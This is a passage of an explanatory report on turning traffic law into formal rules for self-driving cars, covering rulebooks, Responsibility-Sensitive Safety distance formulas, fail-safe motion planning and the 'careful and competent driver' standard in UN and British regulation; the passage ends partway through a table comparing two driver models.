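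Formal rules can also be used to test a car in simulation. *Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process* (Schwammberger, Harper and colleagues, 2022) breaks Highway Code rules into checks on a simulated drive, such as whether the car was indicating left when it passed the turning sign. Several checks can apply at the same moment, so a simulation may reveal that a car proved to obey each rule separately can't obey them together.

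### How often people break the formal rules

Esterle and colleagues ran their monitor on recordings of human drivers at merging sections in Germany and China. Drivers were closer than the safe distance about 8% of the time in Germany and about 4% in China. In both countries, roughly one lane change in four left too little room for the vehicle behind. Violations of the rule on taking turns where two lanes merge were much less common, at about 1% of vehicles in Germany and just over 2% in China.

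Esterle and colleagues found many more violations of the safe distance than an earlier study had, which they attribute to including a reaction time of 1 second in the calculation. The violation rate therefore depends partly on a number the researchers chose. They sensibly treat a rate near 100% as a probable error in the formula, but the 25% rate for lane changes could come from bad driving, a formula stricter than the law, or both. It therefore doesn't show that a quarter of lane changes are illegal. Merging traffic is also unusually tight, so the figures are weak evidence about driving on an open motorway.

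Where other drivers accept shorter gaps, a car that obeys the formula exactly may wait a long time to change lanes, and people will keep moving into the space it leaves in front. Maierhofer and colleagues expect less trouble, because a computer reacts faster than a person and can follow more closely within the same rule. Relaxing the formula until most human drivers comply would reduce these problems, but it would also allow common tailgating.

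### Exceptions and conflicts

Dutch drivers must keep as far right as possible. They don't have to do so in a motorway traffic jam, and an instruction from a police officer overrides both rules. If a programmer enters the first two rules as plain logical statements, the rules contradict each other in every motorway jam, and in ordinary logic any conclusion follows from a contradiction.

Defeasible logic avoids this by treating a rule as a default that holds unless a stronger applicable rule opposes it. The program finds the rule that the car should keep right, looks for rules that conflict with it, finds the one about jams, and compares their rank. Dutch law sets much of this ranking. Traffic signs outrank general rules, temporary signs outrank permanent ones, traffic lights outrank signs about giving way, and an officer's directions outrank them all. Where the law sets no ranking, a specific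 rule normally outranks a general one. Engineers can then write the exceptions into the rule ("keep right unless in a motorway jam or an officer directs otherwise"), which gives a formula that a monitor can use.

*Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) describes a test of this kind of logic on Queensland's overtaking rules. A researcher named Bhuiyan simulated overtaking manoeuvres, had the system decide whether each was safe, and asked domain experts to interpret the simulations for comparison.

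The ranking doesn't always settle which rule prevails. In Germany, traffic on the main carriageway has right of way, but where a lane ends, drivers in the next lane must let vehicles in one at a time. Esterle and colleagues point out that the code doesn't make the second rule an exception to the first, and they ask for an amendment. Dutch law has a general ban on endangering or obstructing traffic, which outranks the detailed rules. Because of open texture, nobody can list in advance every case in which the ban should override them.

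### Ranked rules and a parked truck

Some conflicts between rules arise from the traffic situation rather than the legal text. For example, a truck has stopped in the car's lane, beside a solid centre line. The car can wait behind it, cross the line when the other lane is clear, or squeeze past within the lane with too little room, but each option breaks one rule.

| Option | Leave enough room | Do not cross the solid line | Make progress |
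|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | kept | kept | broken |
| Cross when clear | kept | broken | kept |
| Squeeze past | broken | kept | kept |

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) proposes ranking the rules. In a rulebook, each rule gives every possible drive a violation score, with zero for full compliance. If the ranking is complete, the car compares its options on the top rule and uses the next rule only to break a tie. Suppose leaving room ranks first, making progress second and not crossing the line last. The first rule eliminates squeezing past and the second eliminates waiting, so the car crosses the line. If not crossing the line ranks first, making progress second and leaving room last, the car squeezes past. If making progress ranks last, the car waits. The car always breaks the lowest-ranked of the three rules,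 so each option wins in two of the six possible orders. A rule against collisions ranks above all three, so the car won't cross into oncoming traffic.

Censi and colleagues, who worked at the self-driving company nuTonomy, tried two such rankings on a Renault Zoe. When leaving enough room ranked above staying in the lane, the planned path crossed the lane boundary to pass a stationary vehicle. With the order reversed, the path stayed in the lane but passed too close to the vehicle. A rulebook may also leave two rules unranked, so that each manufacturer can decide their order.

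In another of their experiments, two vehicles suddenly appear in the planner's model of the road about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and the car can't stop in time. If all collisions count equally, the car swerves into the other lane, where it has more distance to brake and hits the vehicle at a lower speed. If avoiding collisions for which it would be at fault takes priority over avoiding those that others cause, it stays in its lane and hits the vehicle coming the wrong way, at a higher speed but with less blame. Censi and colleagues think national regulation should settle such priorities after public debate, and that "it should not be up to engineers to choose these important aspects".

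Their production code had about 15 rules, and they estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. Two hundred rules make 19,900 pairs to rank, but sorting the rules into about a dozen groups, as they suggest, leaves far fewer choices. Alves and Schwammberger doubt that any fixed order will work and expect priorities to depend on the situation. Waymo changed its priorities to rank staying stopped for a school bus above clearing its path. This suggests that a fixed order can work for a particular pair once somebody knows that the two rules conflict.

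### Whether people agree with one ranking

Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021), in *The Reasonable Crowd*, tested whether ordinary drivers' preferences fit a rulebook. Most of them work at Motional, a developer of self-driving cars. They simulated 576 drives, many of them deliberately bad, through 92 traffic situations. On an online job platform, 65 people with driving experience in North America watched pairs of videos of the same situation and picked the more reasonable drive, making 40,560 judgements on 1,682 pairs. Experts who had not seen these answers wrote a rulebook of 14 rules, with the rule against hitting pedestrians and other vulnerable people at the top and the rule against leaving the lane near the bottom.

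The rulebook matched the crowd's overall preference on 78.9% of the pairs it could compare. It could not rank 118 pairs, mostly because their most serious violations fell under unranked rules. The median participant agreed with the crowd 84.1% of the time, about five points more than the experts' ranking did. A random forest, a machine-learning model that is hard to interpret, reached 82.3% after training on the participants' answers. But in one case it rated hitting a pedestrian as better than hitting a vehicle, while 29 of 34 participants chose the opposite. An error like this barely changes the average, but the rulebook prevents it by design.

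The rulebook failed in a case much like the parked truck. One drive passed far too close to a vehicle on its right, and the other moved slightly onto the wrong side of the road. Because staying on the correct side ranked above keeping a safe distance, the rulebook favoured the close pass, but all 14 participants preferred the other drive. People apparently consider how badly a drive breaks each rule, whereas under a strict ranking the smallest breach of a higher rule outweighs any breach of a lower one. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring breaches of the higher rule below a threshold learned from data. That would probably bring the ranking closer to people's judgements, but someone would have to justify the threshold. The evidence is limited, since the simulation had only sunny weather, no traffic lights and no bicycles, and the other vehicles never reacted to the car.

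### Translation by language models

Writing these formulas by hand is slow and requires people who understand both law and logic. *TR2MTL* (Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke, 2024) used language models to translate rules from the German code and the Vienna Convention into metric temporal logic. The study built a set of 50 rules with correct formulas and gave each model two worked examples. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, got 43.75% right (equivalent to 21 of 48 rules) when the examples showed only the answers, and 72.91% (35 of 48) when they also showed the reasoning step by step. These results are no guide to what models can do in late 2026.

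Every formula from the best version was grammatical, and the most common mistake was a wrong logical connective. For example, one rule applies "at roundabouts and crossroads", which means at either. A translation with "and" would apply only at a place that is both, so the monitor would never find a violation, even when the car broke the rule. A grammar check would miss this error, but running the formula on recorded traffic can expose it, because a rule that never applies looks suspicious.

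More recent work also uses language models during the drive. In a system by Cai and colleagues, described in the survey by Manas, Keser and Knoll, a search module finds the traffic laws that apply to the scene, and a language model interprets them for the planner and explains the advice in words. Near a school bus with flashing lights, for example, it advises stopping. This approach handles laws that differ from place to place more easily, but the survey calls it experimental. It also lacks an advantage of a fixed formula, which lawyers can read and dispute before any car uses it.

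Better translation doesn't remove vagueness. German law requires drivers to drive slowly enough to keep constant control of the vehicle. Manas and colleagues replaced vague phrases by hand before giving such rules to the models, in this case with a speed below the maximum limit. A model can translate the new wording perfectly and still produce a bad rule, because a car can slide off an icy road well below the limit.

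### Whether formalising a rule makes law

On one view, formalising a vague rule is making law. A legislature that writes "sufficient distance" leaves the details to drivers and courts. Engineers who replace the phrase with a reaction time of 1 second and a grace period of 3 seconds are making a decision that nobody elected them to make.

The usual reply is that every driving program involves this choice anyway. A self-driving car on a motorway always leaves some gap, whether a programmer typed in the number or a neural network learned it from human drivers. If the rule isn't written down, the same people still make the choice, but it is harder to find.

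I think the reply is right about a single company's car. A company's number binds only its own cars, and a court can still find it too low. But if a regulator adopts the formula as a test that every car must pass, the number binds everyone, and a manufacturer that passed will argue that it has done all the law requires. The formula then has the effect of legislation and needs the same public scrutiny. Vagueness is also useful because a vague rule can fit ice, fog and situations that nobody foresaw. Maierhofer and colleagues explain vagueness in the law partly by the need for courts to decide cases on poor evidence, which matters less when cars record everything.

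A company can answer much of the objection by publishing its formulas as its own reading of the law, with the numbers and the reasons for them. A judge or regulator who thinks 3 seconds is too long after a cut-in can then say so before a crash.

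## Safe distance and blame as formulas

A rule about safe distance is only as exact as the method for calculating that distance. The best-known method comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. All three worked at Mobileye, an Intel-owned maker of driving technology. They start from the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care not to harm others, and try to state exactly what a driver must do to meet it.

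The RSS paper promises that a car following its rules will never cause a crash, but not that it will never be in one. A car in the middle lane of a full motorway can't escape if the cars beside it swerve into it, and it can avoid that risk only by staying off the road. The paper also proves that if every road user followed RSS, there would be no crashes at all, a state it calls utopia.

### Five rules and a proper response

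RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics:

1. Do not run into the car ahead.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on your right of way if others fail to give it.
4. Take care where you cannot see far.
5. Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

Under the third rule, for instance, a car with a green light must still brake for one that is stuck in the junction.

RSS defines two safe distances between any two cars, one along the road and one across it. A situation is dangerous when the gaps in both directions are shorter than these safe distances. Two cars side by side in neighbouring lanes have no gap between them along the road, but they are in no danger until one drifts towards the other.

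Once a situation becomes dangerous, each car must make a proper response. If one car was following the other, the rear car must not accelerate beyond a set limit during a short reaction time. It must then brake at a set minimum rate or harder until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. The front car must not brake harder than a set maximum. If the cars were side by side, both must stop moving towards each other. If they collide, a car that did not respond properly is responsible. A car works out its response to each road user separately and obeys the strictest limit, which keeps the calculation manageable in heavy traffic.

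### The minimum following distance

One car follows another in a single lane. The front car, travelling at speed w, suddenly brakes to a stop at rate c, the hardest braking the model allows for. The rear car, travelling at speed v, takes time r to react and, in the worst case, accelerates at rate a during that time. It then brakes at its guaranteed rate, b.

- During the reaction time the rear car travels v·r + a·r²/2 and reaches a speed of v + a·r.
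- A car that brakes steadily covers its speed squared divided by twice its braking rate, so the rear car needs another (v + a·r)²/(2b) to stop.
- The front car travels w²/(2c) before it stops.

The gap at the start has to cover the difference:

d = v·r + a·r²/2 + (v + a·r)²/(2b) − w²/(2c), or zero if this is negative.

Suppose both cars are driving at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the reaction time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s² and c is 8 m/s². The rear car travels 15.25 metres before it brakes, and the front car needs 56.25 metres to stop. If b is 4 m/s², the rear car brakes for another 120.1 metres, so the minimum gap is about 79 metres. If b is 6 m/s², it brakes for 80.1 metres and the minimum gap is about 39 metres. The table also shows what happens if the front car can brake harder.

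| Rear car's guaranteed braking | Front car brakes at 8 m/s² | Front car brakes at 10 m/s² | Front car stops instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 79 m | 90 m | 135 m |
| 6 m/s² | 39 m | 50 m | 95 m |

### The choice of braking rate

The two values of b describe the same car on the same road. Most cars can brake harder than 6 m/s² on dry asphalt, so b is a commitment about how hard the car will brake whenever the gap becomes too short. Hasuo (2022), a computer scientist who restated the model in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, treats b as the hardest braking that is still comfortable, but others treat it as the least braking the car is capable of.

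A company that raises b from 4 to 6 m/s² halves the gap and fits better into traffic, but its passengers get harsher braking, the driver behind has less time to react, and the tyres have to deliver 6 m/s² every time. A UN regulation on automatic lane keeping treats any braking demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, according to IEEE's overview of its own work on the subject (2022). By that standard, a car with b set to 6 must respond to a slightly short gap with an emergency manoeuvre. Whether that is reasonable can't be determined from physics. The formula replaces the vague word "sufficient" in the German law on following distance with a choice of b.

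Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the values involve a trade-off between realism and usefulness, and write that regulators should set them. If c is infinite, the car must treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, and normal traffic becomes impossible.

A faster reaction also shortens the gap. With b at 6, cutting r from 1 second to 0.5 reduces the distance from 60 metres to 39, while raising b from 4 to 6 reduces it by 40 metres. Delay matters more if part of the driving software runs on a computer outside the car. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) adapts the model to this case. In the example with b at 6, another tenth of a second of delay adds about 4 metres.

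### The proof and its assumptions

The distance formula compares only the places where the two cars stop, so the proof must also rule out a collision before they stop. The proof works if b is smaller than c, because the front car then loses speed faster than the rear car. If their speeds ever match, the front car is slower from then on, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, and starting with a gap longer than d keeps the gap above zero at both times.

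The rest is a proof by induction, which moves from one safe moment to the next. The rear car begins at a standstill and may not set off until the gap is safe. After that, either the gap stays safe for the rest of the drive, or at some moment it shrinks to the minimum, which leaves just enough room for the proper response. The car then brakes until either the gap is safe again or the car has stopped without touching the one in front. If it has stopped, it waits for a safe gap before moving. Both cases lead back to a safe moment, where the same argument applies. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves collision avoidance along the lane using KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion.

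The mathematics is therefore sound, but it holds only under these assumptions:

- The front car never brakes harder than c and never rolls backwards.
- The rear car reacts within r, accelerates by no more than a in the meantime, and then brakes at b or harder.
- b is smaller than c.
- The rear car knows the gap and both speeds correctly.

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) shows that the formula can fail without the third assumption. Suppose the rear car can brake at 9 m/s² and the front car only at 5, with the other values as before. The formula gives a safe distance of zero, because the rear car needs less road to stop. But the rear car is still moving faster when it starts braking, and it gains about 2.4 metres on the front car before their speeds match. If the gap was only a metre, they collide, even though the rear car's calculated stopping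 point is behind the front car's. Koopman and colleagues added a term to the formula for such cases.

Hasuo also points out that each proof covers only one kind of situation, such as following in a lane, while a complete guarantee needs rules for a huge number of them. He suggests that a complex program should drive most of the time, with a simple one taking over whenever an RSS condition is about to fail. This also avoids having to prove anything about the complex program. In situations for which nobody has written a rule, the complex program keeps driving, but without the guarantee.

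### Ice, a hidden child, a missed object and a crowded lane

Intel paid for the research by Koopman and colleagues, one of whom, Jack Weast, worked there. They confirmed the formula for common situations, but their main objection is that braking depends on things a car can hardly know. They calculated the minimum distance between two cars travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h). It was about 40 metres when both cars had good grip, and 727 metres when the rear car was on ice and the front car had excellent grip. No single distance suits all conditions, since 40 metres would be dangerous in winter and 727 metres would make the car useless in summer. Measuring the road's average grip doesn't solve this, because the front car may brake in cleared wheel tracks while the rear car's tyres are on ice slightly to one side. Braking also changes as brakes overheat and tyres wear, and a car that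 hits a fallen boulder stops faster than any value of c allows.

Mobileye's 2017 paper partly addressed this by letting the values differ for wet roads, ice and snow, but that helps only if the car knows which surface it is on. Koopman and colleagues therefore propose dividing the ODD into many small ones, each with its own limits on braking, such as "flat, dry and straight" or "possible ice". The proof holds inside each of these, and the car switches between them, for example by assuming ice before it reaches a bridge in near-freezing weather. They admit that this may look like shuffling the uncertainty around. However, it lets engineers test how often the car assumes a dry road when the road is icy.

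RSS requires the car to allow for road users it cannot see, such as a child behind a parked van, but only for those who behave reasonably. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let the car assume that a hidden pedestrian will not suddenly cut into its path. Suppose a child does so 10 metres ahead, and the car reacts in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s². From 30 km/h, it stops after 8.5 metres. From 50 km/h, it is still travelling at about 43 km/h when it reaches the child. Under RSS, the car is not responsible at either speed if the assumption was reasonable.

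The opposite assumption, that every parked vehicle hides a child about to run out, would cause constant gridlock, according to Koopman and colleagues. They would have the car judge the risk from its surroundings, slowing down near children and slowing to a crawl when a ball rolls into the street. Good drivers do roughly this, but it brings back the judgement that the formula was meant to replace, because the car must estimate how likely a child is to run out.

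RSS can also fail simply because the perception software misses an object. If the software overlooks a motorcycle, the car could hit it while keeping a safe distance from the lorry beyond. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose redundancy, with at least two independent subsystems that can each detect any object. They argue that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving could then support a target of one fatality in a billion hours. This argument assumes that the subsystems fail independently, but heavy rain, for example, could blind two kinds of sensor at once. Whether anyone can prove much about learned perception is a separate and harder question.

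In dense traffic, other drivers keep moving into the gap. A car that enters the middle of a 39-metre gap leaves about 17 metres in front of it and behind it. Under RSS, a driver who cuts in too closely is at fault, but the car behind must still make room if it can do so without causing another crash. If it drops back at 1 metre per second, it needs 22 seconds to restore the gap, and another driver may move in before then. Mobileye's *Vision Zero* (2019) argues that cars can prevent nearly all crashes without reducing the flow of traffic if they brake early and only where there is danger. That may hold for a road full of such cars, but a single car that keeps 39 metres among drivers who keep 20 must either fall back repeatedly or adopt a larger b.

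### What IEEE 2846 settles

RSS, like any rival model, needs assumptions about other road users. IEEE 2846-2022, a standard published in April 2022, lists the kinds of assumption that such a model must consider at a minimum. It covers behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable", which IEEE's overview of the draft defines as technically possible and occurring at a credible or measurable rate. The overview discusses seven situations, including following another road user, meeting oncoming traffic, and approaching a junction with a blocked view.

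For a car following another, the required assumption is that the vehicle ahead will not brake harder than some maximum. The draft gives this maximum as a symbol, without a number. German rules let a self-driving car assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², and the overview describes this and the UN limit on lane keeping as the only such assumptions in regulation as of early 2022. In research on pedestrians, average speeds at crossings were mostly between 1.5 and 2 m/s, but the highest figure for a running pedestrian was 12.4 m/s, about Usain Bolt's top speed. A car would hardly move if it had to assume that someone could run out at that speed from behind every van.

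The standard also has no pass mark for a given situation. It does not cover errors in perception and prediction, and IEEE states that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, explains how to choose and check the values, and IEEE has since approved an amendment, 2846a-2025. The overview calls the standard the only one that provides a framework for acceptable risk. "Framework" is accurate, because a company can comply with the standard and still pick a value that a regulator would reject. An assessor can use the standard to demand a list of the company's assumptions and then question the chosen values.

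### Planning with a way out

A car can also calculate the danger afresh in each scene instead of applying a distance formula written in advance. Pek and Althoff describe one such method in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*. An ordinary planning program first plans a comfortable path based on what other road users will most likely do. A second program then calculates each road user's reachable set, which is every place they could reach over the next few seconds without breaking traffic law. An oncoming car's set, for example, includes the places it could reach by braking or speeding up.

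Reachable sets grow quickly, so a path several seconds long will often run into one. The program therefore approves only the first part of the path, and only if the car could follow it with a fail-safe manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop somewhere it can safely stay. While the car drives this part, the program checks a new path. The car follows the new path if it passes and otherwise carries out the fail-safe manoeuvre it already has, so it never has to find one at the last moment.

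Pek and Althoff tested the method on recordings of dense city traffic and on a BMW 7 Series, which in some tests received random steering and acceleration commands instead of a sensible plan. They concluded that the method could greatly reduce accidents without making the car overly cautious. In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020), Pek, Manzinger and colleagues tested it on critical situations recorded in city traffic. The car carried out only safe manoeuvres, even with a planner that ignored other traffic. This is strong evidence that the check works without a good planner, which matters if the planner is a neural network that nobody can inspect. *SanDRA* (2025) applies the same idea to a car in which a large language model makes the driving decisions. The program goes through a list of possible actions until it finds one it can verify,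 and keeps a fail-safe manoeuvre ready. The tests on recordings are limited because recorded road users cannot react to the car, and Pek and Althoff also assume that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it comes into view.

The reachability paper criticises RSS for relying on other people to follow common-sense rules. Its own method mostly assumes that other people will obey traffic law, although it can adjust when it detects a violation. Both guarantees therefore depend on how others behave. The reachability method is more flexible because its fail-safe manoeuvre can include steering, but the RSS distance is easier to check by hand.

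The method can also deal with hidden road users. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) begins with three collisions in which another vehicle blocked a Waymo car's view. A city bus hid a passenger car in San Francisco in October 2023, a delivery truck hid a cyclist there in February 2024, and an SUV hid a turning vehicle in Phoenix in April 2024. All three collisions caused only minor injuries. The paper's planner keeps track of where a hidden vehicle could be. If the car saw an empty stretch of road a second ago, a vehicle can have entered only part of it since, so the planner can rule out the rest. It also accounts for what the car will see from further along, and keeps a safe option in case a vehicle appears. In a simulated junction with a blocked view, the car avoided collisions without driving very slowly. The guarantee covers hidden road users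 who obey the rules, and assumes perfect perception of everything in view.

### Blame and harm

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give an example in which a car could keep their promise and still hit someone. A pedestrian facing a red light is standing at a crossing as a car approaches on green. The car must brake if she steps out while it still has room to stop, but it is not responsible if she steps out later and it hits her. They conclude that the car can drive at normal speed, "without worrying about the pedestrian". Many careful drivers would still slow down a little if she were looking at her phone.

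The fifth rule narrows the difference, because it requires a car to avoid a crash that somebody else is causing if it safely can. But that duty begins only once the situation is dangerous. The car doesn't have to slow down beforehand in case somebody makes a mistake, unless the assumptions already allow for that mistake. There can even be a crash in which nobody involved is to blame. If a car swerves around a stationary vehicle at the last moment, the car behind may be unable to stop. The car behind was entitled to assume that the car ahead was keeping a safe distance. The driver ahead failed to do so but was not in the collision.

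Suppose one fleet has ten injury crashes per million miles and is to blame for none of them, while another has five and is to blame for one. The first fleet has a perfect RSS record despite having twice as many injury crashes, so a company that reports only the crashes its cars caused would make the worse fleet look better. Blame still matters because it helps to decide who should pay and who should change their behaviour. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets RSS as an obligation not to drive aggressively and a permission to drive assertively, and treats the line between the two as a social one. Hasuo values RSS partly because it clearly limits manufacturers' responsibility, but courts need not accept that limit because they apply their own test of negligence.

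A car can also be blameless under one formula and at fault under another, so *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports its results for RSS and two other models side by side. It generates test crashes, then replays each one with a reference driver in place of the car that was hit, to see whether that driver's braking would have prevented the crash. Its main reference is a model that brakes gradually as the risk grows, which it describes as closer to how people brake than a switch between safe and unsafe, and it uses RSS only as a secondary check.

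## The careful and competent driver as a yardstick

RSS and its rivals help settle when a car is to blame for a crash. The UN and the British parliament have chosen a broader requirement: an ADS must be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. British criminal law already uses this standard for human drivers. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, careless driving falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver, and dangerous driving falls far below it. Courts apply the standard to one piece of driving after it has happened, whereas a regulator has to judge in advance how an ADS will drive everywhere in its ODD.

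### Four drivers outside a school

Suppose a child runs into the road from behind a parked van outside a school. The average driver is a statistic covering everyone on the road, including people who are drunk, exhausted or reading a text. A sober and attentive driver sees the child at once and brakes hard, but may have been passing the school at 30 mph, since alert drivers aren't always cautious. A careful and competent driver has noticed the school and the van and slowed down before the child appears. The best achievable machine might start braking within a tenth of a second and avoid a crash that no human could, but it might also fail to predict that the child will run to a parent waving from the far pavement.

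Care and competence are separate qualities. A rally driver rushing to catch a flight may be highly competent but careless. UN News (2026) reported that an ADS must match or exceed "a competent human driver", which omits care, the more important of the two qualities when driving past a school.

The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a British consultation paper, treats the careful and competent driver as better than average because the average includes impaired and distracted people. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose careful drivers have 1 crash per million miles, while impaired or distracted people drive one mile in ten and crash ten times as often per mile. The average is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 crashes per million miles. An ADS with 40% fewer crashes than average would have 1.14, still more than a careful driver. A company can therefore truthfully advertise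 a car as safer than human drivers even if it falls short of the legal standard.

Britain's Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, considered three standards before the government settled on this one: an ADS could be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. Everyone who responded agreed that self-driving cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but they largely disagreed otherwise. The Scottish Law Commission records a view that all three standards were too low. When the government later proposed "competent and careful", 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

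### The standard in law

UN Regulation 185, which the UN forum adopted in June 2026, requires "as a general concept" that an ADS be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. In early December it was not yet binding. Under a notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties to the 1958 agreement object within six months. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that countries that belong only to the 1998 agreement decide how much of the parallel text to bring into their own law.

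In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to ensure that self-driving cars are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that British roads are safer than they would be without these cars. The transport secretary must have particular regard to the statement when deciding whether a car may drive itself on public roads. Gardner (2026), a lawyer at Shoosmiths, expects the UN rules to shape the technical requirements while the Act governs authorisation and enforcement.

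The draft statement of June 2026 requires only that the cars be as safe as careful and competent drivers. The Department for Transport argued that a higher standard would go beyond the UN rules and delay the cars, and that nobody has defined what "higher than careful and competent" means. The last argument is weak, because the department itself says that no clear definition of careful and competent driving has emerged either. Instead of a definition, the draft lists ten principles. For example, cars should respond to hazards proactively, adapt to the weather, and behave in ways that other road users understand.

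Members of the public had similar difficulty with the phrase. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) drew on six workshops in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, with separate groups for drivers and non-drivers. Participants found "careful and competent" ambiguous but broadly accepted it once they understood that it meant better than average. Many drivers thought most people already drive this way, while many non-drivers said they felt unsafe on the road. When considering descriptions of crashes, participants often assumed that a careful and competent driver would have avoided them, a much higher standard than any real driver meets.

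### Two ways to apply it

The UN regulation does not specify how a manufacturer should show that its car meets the standard, so countries had to address this in the accompanying guidance. On 31 May 2026, Britain proposed that manufacturers explain how they interpret and apply the standard, and that the guidance recognise two kinds of method, according to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation (*ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026).

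One method uses a reference driver, a defined model of a human driver. Engineers put the model and the ADS into the same simulated situation and compare what happens. In the other, behaviour-based method, assessors list what careful and competent drivers do, such as slowing down where they cannot see far, and check whether the car does the same.

The revised wording, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, lets manufacturers use either method or a combination, with no presumption that any option is better. Manufacturers must account for national differences and select and process any data on human drivers appropriately. The guidance is still a draft. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), it could be adopted in March 2027 at the earliest, about two months after the regulation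 itself may take effect.

Allowing both methods makes sense, because a reference driver gives exact answers about a few kinds of emergency, while an examiner can also judge ordinary driving. But allowing both also lets a manufacturer choose the test its car is most likely to pass. The manufacturer has to explain its choice, which helps only if an assessor is willing to reject the explanation.

Britain's draft favours defining the careful and competent driver by behaviours. The agency that runs British driving tests has helped to adapt its examiners' assessment framework for self-driving cars. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a more specific definition for lane-keeping systems, under which a careful and competent driver is someone good enough to enter the training programme for Dutch driving examiners. This would tie the phrase to a group of people whose driving others can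 observe.

The Department for Transport reasons that if a car behaves as careful and competent drivers do, cars of that type will be as safe as those drivers. This assumes that the car's behaviour in an assessment indicates how it will behave elsewhere, but an examiner who saw only a Waymo car's initial stop for a school bus would have given the car a pass.

### The demand for objective criteria

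In January 2026, NHTSA asked for comments on the draft UN rules. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, replied that a hypothetical human driver is useful as a general concept but is "by itself insufficient without objective evaluation criteria". Manufacturers that certify their own cars need such criteria to know what they are certifying, and NHTSA needs them to check the cars if doubts arise later.

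The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), carmakers' American trade association, raised almost the same objection. It wrote that the standard "lacks objective measurement criteria" and doesn't define the human baseline, and it recommended measures and pass marks for particular scenarios. Agreement between a consumer organisation and the industry it monitors is good evidence that the problem is real. But Consumer Reports wants someone independent to assess each manufacturer's safety claims, while the Alliance wants to keep self-certification and argues that outside reviewers also rely on subjective judgement.

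Manufacturers need criteria for at least the common emergencies, because they design a car before there is a crash to examine or any witnesses to hear. Defenders of the broad standard can point out that courts have long judged drivers by similar words without a formula, but courts have that evidence. An older UN regulation already supplies some of the criteria manufacturers need.

### The two drivers in Regulation 157

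UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping on motorways. The original text (Lexploria) sets specific conditions for some situations and uses the competent and careful driver as the standard for the rest. An annex (amended version, MarkLines) describes two models of such a driver. Engineers can use either model to decide whether a human could have prevented a given crash, in which case the automated driving system must prevent it too.

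"Performance model 1" is an attentive driver who only brakes. When another car cuts in, the driver's response follows a fixed sequence:

- The driver notices when the centre of the other car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane.
- Recognising the risk takes 0.4 seconds, and starting to brake takes another 0.75 seconds.
- Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².
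- The driver brakes only if a collision is less than 2 seconds away at the current speeds.

Suppose the ADS is travelling at 60 km/h, and a car in the next lane starts to cut in at a steady 40 km/h. The gap between them shrinks at 20 km/h, or 5.56 metres per second, so it shrinks by 6.4 metres in the 1.15 seconds before the model brakes. While the braking builds up, the gap shrinks by another 2.9 metres and the difference in speed falls to 3.3 metres per second. The gap shrinks by a further 0.7 metres (3.3² divided by twice 7.6) as full braking removes the rest of the difference, which brings the total to 10 metres.

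A crash counts as preventable if the gap is more than about 10 metres when the other car leaves the centre of its lane. With a gap of 9 metres, the modelled driver hits the other car with a speed difference of about 14 km/h, and an ADS that did the same would not fail this test. The annex acknowledges that an ADS may be able to prevent some crashes that a human could not, but it doesn't use the model to require this.

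The threshold is sensitive to the reaction time. If the model reacted half a second sooner, it would avoid a crash whenever the gap was more than about 7 metres.

"Performance model 2", the Fuzzy Safety Model, represents a driver who anticipates. In fuzzy logic, a condition can be partly true, so the model can treat a gap as somewhat unsafe and brake gently. It first checks whether the other car is moving sideways fast enough to get in front of the ADS before the ADS has passed it. It then calculates the distance at which a cautious driver would start to slow down and the much shorter distance at which a crash is imminent. It reacts in 0.75 seconds and brakes at up to 4 m/s² as a precaution and up to 6 m/s² in an emergency.

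At the same speeds, precautionary braking starts when the gap is below about 42 metres and reaches 4 m/s² at about 29 metres. Harder braking starts below about 8 metres.

| Gap when the other car starts to cut in | Model 1 | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| 35 m | Keeps its speed until the gap is 11 m, then brakes at 7.6 m/s² | Brakes at about 2 m/s² |
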